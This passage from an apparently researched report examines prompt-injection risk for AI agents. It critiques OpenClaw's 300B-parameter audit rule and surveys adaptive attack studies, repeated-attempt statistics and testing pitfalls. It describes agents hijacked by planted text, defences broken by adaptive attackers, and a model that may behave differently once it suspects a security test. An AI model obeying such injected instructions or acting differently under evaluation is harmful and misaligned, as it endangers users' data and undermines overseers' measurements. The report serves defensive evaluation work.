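Thinking also made the agents less predictable. Without it, 91% of the variation in Qwen3-8B's results depended on which situation the agent was in when it read the injection. With thinking, this fell to 62%, so more depended on how the reasoning went in a given run. Agents could notice the planted text and still be hijacked. On the less predictable banking tasks, most hijacked runs also discussed it early in their reasoning. For travel tasks, where the average benefit of thinking was under 5 points, a comparison with one run per task would make thinking look harmful 14% of the time.

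*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that thinking raised attack success in nearly every test on Qwen-Flash, another Alibaba model, the opposite of its effect on Qwen3. On banking tasks, one type of injection worked 33% of the time without thinking and 66% with it. The paper's explanation is that thinking made the model better at carrying out planted orders but no better at detecting them. This fits the results of *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), which tested several models on identifying prompt attacks and found that every one did worse with a modest amount of reasoning than with none.

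A possible reason for the mixed results, proposed in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), is that inference compute adds more resistance to models that already have some, for instance from training on attacks. The paper found that model scale didn't explain the pattern. Nemotron is an exception only if its 6% reflects real resistance rather than incompetence.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) shows that very little reasoning can sometimes be enough to resist prompt injection. The researchers gave GPT-6 Luna 48 small tasks on simulated web pages, such as deciding which of two numbers was larger. They made two attacked versions of each page, one with a comment asserting a wrong answer and one with a comment misstating what the numbers meant. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's answer.

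| Instructions to the model | No reasoning | Low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34 of 96 (35%) | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Weigh outside claims against the page's records | 19 of 96 (20%) | 4 of 96 (4%) |

At low effort, the model used about 30 reasoning tokens on average and responded in just under 2 seconds. Reasoning and the cautious instruction worked best together, which fits the idea that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has. But these attacks contained false claims but no orders, and each task took a single click. Reasoning may have helped because the model worked out the sum for itself, which would not help it decide whether to obey an email.

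### A small model with reasoning against a larger one without

A small model that reasons can resist prompt injection better than a larger one that doesn't. In the clearest case with published model sizes, Jia and colleagues' banking tests, attacks succeeded 38% of the time on Qwen3-8B with thinking and 94% on Qwen3-14B without it. Reasoning explains less than half of that 56-point gap. Attacks succeeded less often on the smaller model both when neither model used thinking (60% against 94%) and when both did (38% against 69%). The tests also started from partial runs by Qwen3-8B, so the larger model had to continue work that another model had begun.

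b³ has a similar result for product tiers. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning had a vulnerability score of 0.31, while GPT-5.1, a newer flagship, scored worse than 0.34 without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had reasoning on when it came first, ahead of larger Claude models, but it also ranked third with reasoning off, so reasoning can't take most of the credit.

On a laptop, reasoning mostly makes an agent slower, while a larger model needs more memory. Reasoning is therefore easy to try on a model that already fits, but it can make the model less resistant to injection, as it did with Nemotron-Nano-8B, which is the same size as Qwen3-8B.

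## Size thresholds in deployment rules

OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent software, has a security audit command that checks an installation for risky settings. It reports a critical problem if an agent runs on a model with 300 billion parameters or fewer, unless the owner sandboxes every session and turns off the agent's web tools. The rule applies equally to an 8B model on a laptop and a 235B model on a server, but not to a 301B model.

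OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, the official list of findings, gives this one the same top severity as exposing the software to the public internet. But the audit only warns owners, who can ignore or suppress the finding.

### Which settings trigger the finding

The details below come from copies of the code made in March and April 2026. Later releases may differ, but the rule itself was still in use in the autumn. According to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), a summary of one user's experiment, version 2026.9.3 raised a critical finding for a 1.5B Qwen model that had web access and no sandbox.

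The March copy of OpenClaw checks each agent's main model and its fallbacks, the models the agent switches to when the main one fails. A single small fallback triggers the finding. The check skips models configured only for images, although images can also contain planted text.

The finding drops from critical to informational only if the owner has sandboxed all sessions and turned off web search, page fetching and the browser. A test in OpenClaw (2026) requires the finding to stay critical for an 8B model with no web tools and no sandbox. However, OpenClaw's documentation has described the rule since January 2026 as a warning about small models that have web tools and no sandbox, which suggests that either precaution would be enough. By default, page fetching and the browser are on and sandboxing is off, so a new installation with a small local model starts with a critical finding.

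The check doesn't cover email. If an assistant running on a 4B model read messages from strangers, the finding would be merely informational as long as the assistant had a sandbox and no web tools. The finding would still include advice against using small models for untrusted input. But the attack in the inbox scenario needs only the tool that marks a message as read, so using a sandbox and removing web tools wouldn't stop it.

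### How the code works out a model's size

The audit reads a model's size from its name, not from a list of sizes. It looks for a number followed directly by the letter b. The number must come at the start of the name or after a character such as a hyphen or colon, with at most one letter in between, so the audit reads Gemma-3n-E4B as 4B. It uses the largest size if it finds several, and passes the model if it finds none.

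| Model name | Size read from the name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gemma3:4b | 4B | Flagged |
| gpt-oss:120b | 120B | Flagged |
| mistral-large-3:675b | 675B | Passes |
| mixtral-8x7b | None | Passes |
| nemotron-3-ultra | None | Passes |
| Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B | 52B | Flagged |

The first three results are what the rule intends. Mixtral-8x7B has only 47B parameters in total, but it passes because the x in its name keeps the pattern from matching. Nemotron 3 Ultra would pass at any threshold because its name contains no size, and so would the 4B Gemma model if its owner installs it as gemma3:latest.

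The last row shows the opposite error. Bartlett (2026), in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, reports that Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and links to a copy with the name in that row. The code can't parse "1T", so it uses the 52B that follows, which is apparently the number of active parameters. It therefore applies the same limit to total parameters for some models and active parameters for others. OpenSkyNet, a project derived from OpenClaw, contains the same function and will make the same mistakes.

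The hosted GPT, Claude and Gemini models pass the check because their names don't include a size. The check therefore mostly separates open-weight models whose names include a size from everything else. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite passes, for example, although attacks on it succeeded 41.9% of the time, the highest rate among the 19 models in Nguyen and colleagues' command-line tests.

### Warnings for particular names

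A separate check covers some hosted models. It gives a warning, one level below critical, for any model with "haiku" in its name, for GPT models below GPT-5 and for Claude models below 4.5. A test in OpenClaw (2026) requires the check to warn about Claude Haiku 4.5 but not about Opus 4.5.

The name patterns go out of date quickly. The March version recognized only Claude 4.5, so it would have labeled the newer Opus 4.6 "Below Claude 4.5". An April copy of OpenClaw accepts later Claude versions, but its GPT pattern still accepts only GPT-5, so it would warn that any GPT-6 model is from a generation below GPT-5. The open-weight gpt-oss:120b gets the same warning in addition to a critical finding for its size.

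No pattern covers Google's models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro gets no warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 does get one, although attacks in the Arena succeeded more than six times as often on Gemini as on Haiku.

### From three Claude models to every model

OpenClaw's documentation cites the Arena results to support its advice on models and says, "Robustness tracked capability within a model family". Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the Arena, saw this pattern in the three Claude 4.5 models but found no significant link between robustness and capability across all 13 models.

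OpenClaw's sentence is accurate for those three models and could justify preferring Opus 4.5 to Haiku 4.5. It doesn't justify a single size limit for Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, because such a limit compares models across families. The 300B limit can't have come from these results, because the documentation included it by 21 January 2026, before the Arena paper appeared in March.

Even among one developer's models, higher-tier models aren't reliably more secure. Claude Sonnet 4 was more secure than the higher-tier Opus 4 on the b³ benchmark.

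The documentation calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" of defence and also recommends sandboxing and tool restrictions. It considers smaller models usually fine for a chat-only assistant that has no tools and reads only trusted input.

### The case for a threshold

A size threshold takes almost no work to apply, because it requires only reading a number from a model's name. Owners can also predict the result before they run the audit. Osawa and Drew report in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* that volunteers still manage OpenClaw, one of the fastest-growing open-source projects. These volunteers could hardly test attacks on every model that someone might install, and results for one version of a model can be out of date by the next.

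The rule is also a precaution, because small models may more often lack training against prompt injection and the filters that large providers add, even if neither depends on parameter count. There is little evidence about the training, though, because developers rarely say how much of it each model receives.

The 300B limit is high enough to catch nearly every model that people run at home. At 4 bits per weight, a common level of compression, the weights of a 300B model take up:

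300 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 150 GB

The code contains no explanation for the 300B limit, but the limit works fairly well as a test of whether a model could run on someone's own computer. A good home graphics card has 24 or 32 GB of memory. Bartlett notes that even the smallest compressed copy of Mistral Large 4 is 233 GB, which makes it a model for servers. The limit is unusual as a definition of "small". A usage report discussed in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* classifies models below 15B as small and those of 70B or more as large.

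Some owners have also had good experiences with flagship models. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the file. Irarrázaval suspects that a smaller or less capable model would have done worse, but didn't test one, and notes that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 to resist prompt injection. The assistant also had help from its instructions, which forbade it to reveal the file or reply to emails, and from a note it wrote in its memory after about 500 messages that they were probably part of a security exercise.

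### When size would be a good proxy

A size threshold can work even if size doesn't cause resistance, as long as resistance rises fairly steadily with size, so that models above the threshold are usually safer than models below it. Nguyen and colleagues' tests include eight open-weight models from 3B to 70B, not counting versions with injection training. The rank correlation between size and attack success, recomputed from their published rates, is +0.12, where −1 would mean that every larger model was safer. Without the 70B model, whose rate comes from a smaller set of runs, it is −0.07. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate trend in either direction, but these results don't support a size threshold.

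A size threshold also works only if differences between model families are small compared with the effect of size. In the same tests, attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B and 10.4% on Qwen3-4B, a gap of almost 20 points between models of similar size. The 27B version of Gemma 3 did only 5 points better than the 12B version. Training a model to resist injection can make an even larger difference, as it did for gpt-oss 20B in He and colleagues' tests, but a size rule would treat the trained and untrained versions the same.

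The risk also depends on the agent's job. When Wang used the same mechanism to plant false facts and preferences in agents, it contaminated 98.9% of security-analysis tasks, 36.7% of information-retrieval tasks and 27.8% of code-recommendation tasks. Contamination isn't quite the same as prompt injection, but a difference this large suggests that a rule based only on the model leaves out much of what affects the risk.

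Anyone setting a threshold also needs reliable measurements of both size and resistance. The sizes of most leading hosted models are secret, and outside estimates are very uncertain. Resistance is hard to compare even on OpenClaw. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent tasks, inserted attacks written by its automated attacker Shade, and replayed the tasks on the model, partly inside OpenClaw. The report advises caution in comparing models, because Shade had trained against Claude models and because replaying a recording on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. An attacker trained on Claude may be less effective against other models, which would make them look safer than they are.

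Public attack collections can be even more misleading. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but had failed to transfer to any closed model, and shared the full set only with government AI institutes. This is a responsible way to publish attacks, but if the 95 were used to compare Qwen with the same closed models, the closed models would look perfectly safe because the researchers had chosen attacks that failed on them.

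Finally, people can game a size threshold. Owners of self-hosted models can often rename them, and developers can leave the size out of the name. Even a rule based on true sizes would be easy to pass with a mixture-of-experts model, because adding rarely used sub-networks raises the total parameter count without increasing the number used for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 285B parameters in total and falls below the 300B limit, while V4.1-Flash has 552B and passes. Yet V4.1-Flash uses only 8B parameters per token while it reads its input, compared with 13B active parameters for V4-Flash. There is no sign that DeepSeek designed these models to pass such a rule.

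### Sorting models at 30B, 100B and 300B

The table below applies three thresholds to 14 published results for models of known size. It uses each model's true total parameter count, so it leaves out errors from inferring size from model names. The results come from Nguyen and colleagues' command-line tests, the b³ benchmark and the Arena's replay of earlier attacks.

A model counts as vulnerable if attacks succeeded at least 20% of the time or, on b³, if its score was at least 0.40. These cut-offs are arbitrary. A false alarm is a non-vulnerable model that the rule flags, and a miss is a vulnerable model that it passes.

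| Test | Model | Total size | Result | 30B limit | 100B limit | 300B limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 29.9% | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Command line | Qwen3-4B | 4B | 10.4% | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| Command line | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 22.0% | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Command line | Gemma-3-12B | 12B | 18.7% | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
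| Command line | Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 20.9% | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Command line | Gemma-3-27B | 27B | 13.8% | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| Command line | Qwen2.5-32B | 32B | 25.7% | Miss | Correct | Correct |
| Command line | Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 29.6% | Miss | Correct | Correct |
| b³ | gpt-oss 20B | 20B | 0.45 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| b³ | Qwen3-32B | 32B | 0.59 | Miss | Correct | Correct |
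| b³ | gpt-oss 120B | 117B | 0.44 | Miss | Miss | Correct |
| b³ | Kimi K2 Thinking | About 1,000B | 0.34 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Arena replay | Qwen3 VL 235B | 235B | 53% | Miss | Miss | Correct |
| Arena replay | Kimi K2, thinking on | About 1,000B | 30% | Miss | Miss | Miss |

The totals are easier to judge next to a rule that ignores size and flags everything.

| Rule | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Vulnerable among flagged | Vulnerable among passed |
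|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B limit | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 100B limit | 8 | 3 | 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| 300B limit | 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 2 |
| Flag every model | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 of 14 | None passed |

A 30B limit does worse than chance on these results, since the models it passes are more often vulnerable than the models it flags. A higher limit misses fewer vulnerable models, but only because it flags more models overall. At 300B the rule is correct for 10 of 14 models, the same as flagging every model. All three false alarms remain at every limit, because the models that resisted best in the command-line tests were all smaller than 30B.

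The comparison at 300B depends entirely on Kimi K2, the only model above the limit. It counts as safe on b³ and vulnerable in the Arena replay, which was a hard test because it used only attacks that had already worked. If Kimi K2's 30% result there counted as safe, the 300B limit would be correct 11 times, compared with 9 for flagging everything, but one model is too little evidence for choosing a limit.

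Mixing tests also puts the two largest models in the replay at a disadvantage, because neither was run on the easier command-line tests. But the 30B limit fails within the command-line tests too. Three of the six models it flags were vulnerable, and so were both of the models it passes. A different cut-off would change the counts without helping the 300B limit. For example, raising the cut-off from 20% to 25% would turn Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B into false alarms, and the 300B limit and the rule that flags everything would each be correct 8 times.

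### What the two kinds of error cost

OpenClaw's rule could still make sense if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Let q be the probability that a model is vulnerable, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the model is worthwhile when:

q · M > (1 − q) · F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M)

Suppose missing a vulnerable model is 20 times as bad as restricting an agent needlessly. Flagging a model is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 5% chance (1/21) of being vulnerable. A size threshold improves on a single rule for all models only if small models are above that 5% level and large ones are below it. The table gives no evidence that models above 300B are that safe. An owner who takes the precautionary argument seriously should therefore sandbox the agent whatever its model's size.

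ClawBeat's account of the experiment on version 2026.9.3 supports this. The agent, running on a 4B Qwen model, could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder and run commands on the computer. It had these permissions because there was no sandbox, so a trillion-parameter model would have had them too.

False alarms do more harm when the agent needs the web to do its job. If F equals M, for instance, the break-even point rises to 50%, and the rule's mistakes about small models start to matter. An owner can also clear the finding by switching to a hosted model, but that sends private data to another company and may not reduce the risk. Replacing Qwen3-4B with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite would satisfy the size check, but attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' tests succeeded four times as often on the Gemini model. Almost every model that fits on a home computer triggers the finding, so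 it doesn't help owners choose between them.

### Legal thresholds that burden large models

Some AI laws also set thresholds, but they measure training compute instead of parameters and put the burden on large models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws target dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, which become more likely with more training compute. Neither threshold covers an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 1/14 of the EU threshold and 1/140 of California's, but OpenClaw gives that model a critical finding. The rules are consistent because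 a model can be too weak to help anyone build a weapon and still obey an email that tells it to hide a deadline. Under the EU Act, a developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

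## Testing a model in place of counting its parameters

Test attacks directly measure whether attackers can hijack an agent, whereas a size threshold is only an attempt to predict this. Testing is also possible when a model's size is secret. But it takes more effort than reading the parameter count in a model's name, and a careless test can make a vulnerable agent look safe.

### The rule, step by step

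Under a test-based rule, an agent may read untrusted content with a given set of tools only after it has passed a test with those tools. The steps are the same for a 4B model and a trillion-parameter one:

1. Fix the exact model version and its settings, including compression, reasoning, the system prompt and any filters. The result covers only that combination.
2. Give the agent the tools, permissions and kinds of task it will have in real use, with fake accounts in place of real ones.
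3. Let the attacker see what happened and revise the attack. Develop attacks on some tasks and measure their success on others.
4. Count an attack as successful if the agent takes the harmful action, and report each kind of harm separately.
5. Run the same tasks without attacks, to check that the agent is still useful.
6. Test again after any change to the model, its settings, its tools or its instructions.

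The owner should choose the pass mark before seeing the results and base it on what the agent can do. The acceptable attack success rate is higher for an assistant that can only mark emails as read than for one that can pay bills.

Published scores are a poor substitute for the second step, because moving an attack from one part of an agent's input to another can change which of two models resists it better. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models in AgentDojo's simulated workplace an extra tool that the attacker controlled. They put the same text in either the tool's output or its description, which a model reads before choosing a tool. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs of models,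 35 changed order between the two placements.

For most of the models, testing only the tool output would have made little difference, since it understated the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 points. But an owner can't tell in advance whether a model is one of the exceptions. Owners can skip the description test for an email assistant that uses only its developer's own tools, but not for an agent that loads tools written by strangers.

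An attack's success also depends on what the user asks for. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much each request left for outside content to decide. When the user told GPT-4o-mini to do whatever a to-do list said, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request.

An average can also hide the most important harm. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent against five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the five largest files in the user's cloud drive and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* points out that getting the agent to run a malicious script was both easy and very damaging, while some other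 goals were only easy or only damaging.

The fifth step is needed because an agent that refuses to open any email would pass an attack test. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and ProtectAI, two filters that screen tool results, lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

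P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to the lowest and highest success rates in the Arena.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Nearly 100% |

A 17-fold difference after one attempt shrinks to less than threefold after 100, so success rates that allow different numbers of attempts are not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The study scored the new method on the best of 392 responses to each request and the older one on a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

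Real attempts are usually not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent obeys a planted email half the time in 10 scenarios and never in 90 others. Its average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts will succeed at least once in 40% of scenarios. The true figure is 10%, because attempts never succeed in the other 90 scenarios, however often they are repeated.

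CAISI's results show the same effect. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate for the five goals from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the success rate rises from 4.7% for one attempt to 63.0% for 100. Independent attempts would give 99%. But in a small test of a 1.5B Qwen model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated attempts were close to independent.

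A tester can allow for these differences between cases without running thousands of attempts on each. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If R(n) is the share of cases broken within n attempts, the share broken within a larger number N is roughly:

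R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) · (n / N)^α

The tester estimates α from the first n attempts. α is low when many cases are very hard to break. If 100 attempts break 40% of cases and α is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts should break about 70%. Treating every case as equally easy to break would give 99%. In jailbreak tests, this method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

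Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. An attacker who does learn can succeed more often than they predict, and even more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

### What zero successes show

An agent that resists 300 attacks in a row may still have a success rate of about 1%. At that rate, 300 failures in a row would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The upper limit at 95% confidence comes from solving this equation:

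(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%

When a large number of attempts n all fail, the shortcut 3/n gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. If an email assistant receives 200 hostile emails a year, an upper limit of 1% means up to about two hijacks a year, and the owner can consider that number together with the damage each would do.

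In *Learning to Inject*, one standard attack failed in all 144 test cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper puts the upper limit on the attack's success rate at 2.6%, using a slightly more cautious method than the shortcut.

The 300 attempts also have to be independent. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a multi-step adaptive attack as one trial, however many revisions it contains. By that rule, a tester who rewrites the same email 300 times without success has only one result. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

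### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported attack success rate for most of them was originally near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence and raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

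They used four methods of attack: following the model's gradients, training a language model by reinforcement learning, running a genetic search, and holding a competition with more than 500 human participants. Each method repeated the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result and using the score to choose the next attack.

Spotlighting marks part of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With these defences, attack success rates were as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks but above 95% for the genetic search. For Meta SecAlign, which relies on injection training, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

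Many successful attacks looked like routine workplace rules, such as a policy requiring an extra step before the agent could finish the user's task. A filter that blocked all such text would also block many genuine messages.

These are worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attacker's computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see a filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email could not. The tests also differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Results also depend on the choice of adaptive attacker. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. A genetic search by He and colleagues hijacked an 8B version of Meta SecAlign in only 5 of 40 cases, far below the 96% in Nasr and colleagues' tests, though the two studies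 may have used different versions of the model. A low rate against one adaptive attacker is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Newer tools make adaptive testing easier. AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, uses a language model to analyze which attacks worked, suggest possible reasons the others failed, and write a new one. With only six rounds per attacker goal, and feedback only on whether each attack succeeded, it raised attack success on GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter from 0% to 28.0%.

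*IterInject* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to compare models using fixed attacks. It used 248 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives agents prepared tool results. It ran them first with a starting attack and then with revisions based on feedback. The percentages below are recomputed from its counts.

| Model | Starting attack only | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.4% | 34.7% |
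| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.2% | 95.6% |

All four models would pass a test with a 5% limit if the tester used only the results in the first column. With revisions, all four far exceed that limit, and the differences between them become large. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 285B parameters, did much worse than the 27B Qwen model.

Adaptive attackers don't defeat everything. In November, *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared several attackers on AgentDojo. The paper's own tool either writes an injection for each of 132 techniques in a published catalogue and revises the ones that fail, or repeatedly revises AgentDojo's standard attack. The comparison also included the 4B attacker that Yin and colleagues had trained.

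| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, one attempt | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, catalogue of techniques, up to 529 attempts | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, revising the standard attack, up to 601 attempts | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker, up to 41 attempts on Qwen and 100 on Haiku | 84.1% | 5.2% |

The standard attack succeeded about two and a half times as often against Qwen as against Haiku. After hundreds of revisions, the attack succeeded 11 times as often against Qwen. Haiku belongs to Anthropic's cheapest tier, so a rule based on tier would have rated it lower. However, the Haiku test covered only 97 scenarios, and 6 successful attacks in 97 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%.

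Again, the attacker that succeeded most often did not find the widest variety of weaknesses. Yin and colleagues' attacker broke about twice as many Qwen scenarios as AutoPI's catalogue search, but it succeeded with 21 of 34 broad techniques, while AutoPI succeeded with 31.

### What can spoil a test

The most common problem with these tests is that they rely on old attacks. Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random sample of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on the rest. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings, so the weakness extended beyond the office tasks.

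A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Irarrázaval's email assistant may have done so once it suspected a security exercise. A model may recognize a well-known benchmark whose tasks and fictional users appeared in its training data. Testers can reduce this risk by using realistic accounts, spreading attacks among ordinary messages and clearing the agent's memory between runs. They can't eliminate it, because a model may notice clues that people overlook.

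Scoring errors can create a difference between two equally vulnerable agents. If attacks truly succeed at a rate p, and a judge catches a share c of the real successes and wrongly counts a share w of the failures, the measured rate is:

measured rate = c · p + w · (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both agents and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes for the first agent, but 90% and 30% for the second. They also note that judges in one jailbreak study often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

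False alarms matter even more when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 0.5%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts only 2% of failures as successes will produce a measured rate of 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate. A person should therefore read every apparent success when there are only a few, along with a sample of the apparent failures.

Checking what the agent did avoids some of these errors. *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, found that an agent can recognize that text came from outside and still act on a malicious value in it, such as an account number. So the check has to cover the details of a tool call as well as which tool the agent used. The opposite mistake is to count an agent as hijacked because it mentioned the injected instruction. Nguyen and colleagues told their judge not to count noticing,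 quoting or reasoning about the instruction unless it changed what the agent did. Automatic checks can also be faulty, and CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before using them.

A weak model can also pass through security by incompetence. *RAISED* (2026) explains that in InjecAgent's data-theft cases, an attack counts as successful only if the agent both obtains the private data and sends it to the attacker. An agent that obeys the order but fails partway through therefore counts as safe. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by giving Qwen3.6-35B each attacker's task as a direct request, up to 50 times, to see which tasks it could complete. For example, if attacks succeed in 8 of 100 scenarios but the model can complete the attacker's task in only 20 of them, the attack success rate is 8% overall but 40% in the scenarios where an attack could have worked.

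### Current models still fail

The newest flagship models still follow some injected instructions. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, adds attacks based on real incidents to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of test cases on Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% on GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% on Claude Fable 5.2.

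PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, so its results are better evidence that these failures exist than that one flagship is safer than another. They also show why an upgrade calls for a new test. On this benchmark, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was less safe than Kimi K3, with a failure rate of 50.0% compared with 31.4% and a margin of error of about 7 points on each.

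### Whether a small team can afford this

Thousands of attacks on a hosted model can cost more than a small company or volunteer project can afford. Even Damianakis and Psounis left out the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

A smaller test on a local model costs much less. AutoPI's shorter search, which makes up to 133 attempts per scenario, used 29 GPU-hours for about 91,000 attempts on Qwen3.6-35B. A team with 50 scenarios of its own would need at most 6,650 attempts, which would take about two GPU-hours at that rate. On a hosted model, the same attempts would cost about $330 at an assumed 5 cents each. The staff time to build the fake accounts and write reliable checks would probably cost more than running the attempts either way.

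Teams can also start with a handful of fixed attacks and reject the model without further testing if the agent fails. The *IterInject* results show that passing such a test is not enough to approve a model.

Shared benchmarks save a team much of the setup work. AgentDojo and the Arena's 41 scenarios are public, Ma and colleagues released their attack tool with a library of finished attacks, and CAISI published its corrected version of AgentDojo. None of these includes the team's own tools, and developers can train their models on anything public. A team could use a shared benchmark to choose two or three candidate models and keep its own scenarios for the final test.

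Government evaluators could attack each major model once, using skilled people and plenty of computing power, and publish the results. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already have the Arena's full set of attacks. CAISI has also compared DeepSeek's models with leading US models and reported in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that DeepSeek's were easier to hijack.

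Most official work on evaluation doesn't yet cover this need. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, excludes red-teaming and tests of agents. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, which would help with the problem of old attacks, but it will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft from August that offers organizations a four-stage method for designing their own tests, including tests of agents, which may help a small team plan the testing it still has to do.

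A team that can't run even a short test doesn't know how its agent will respond to a planted email. It should give the agent only the permissions it would give one that had failed the test.

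## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

An email assistant with no way to send anything can't forward the user's inbox to an attacker, whichever model it runs on. Several security rules therefore set an agent's permissions by the harm it could do after a successful injection, regardless of the model's size.

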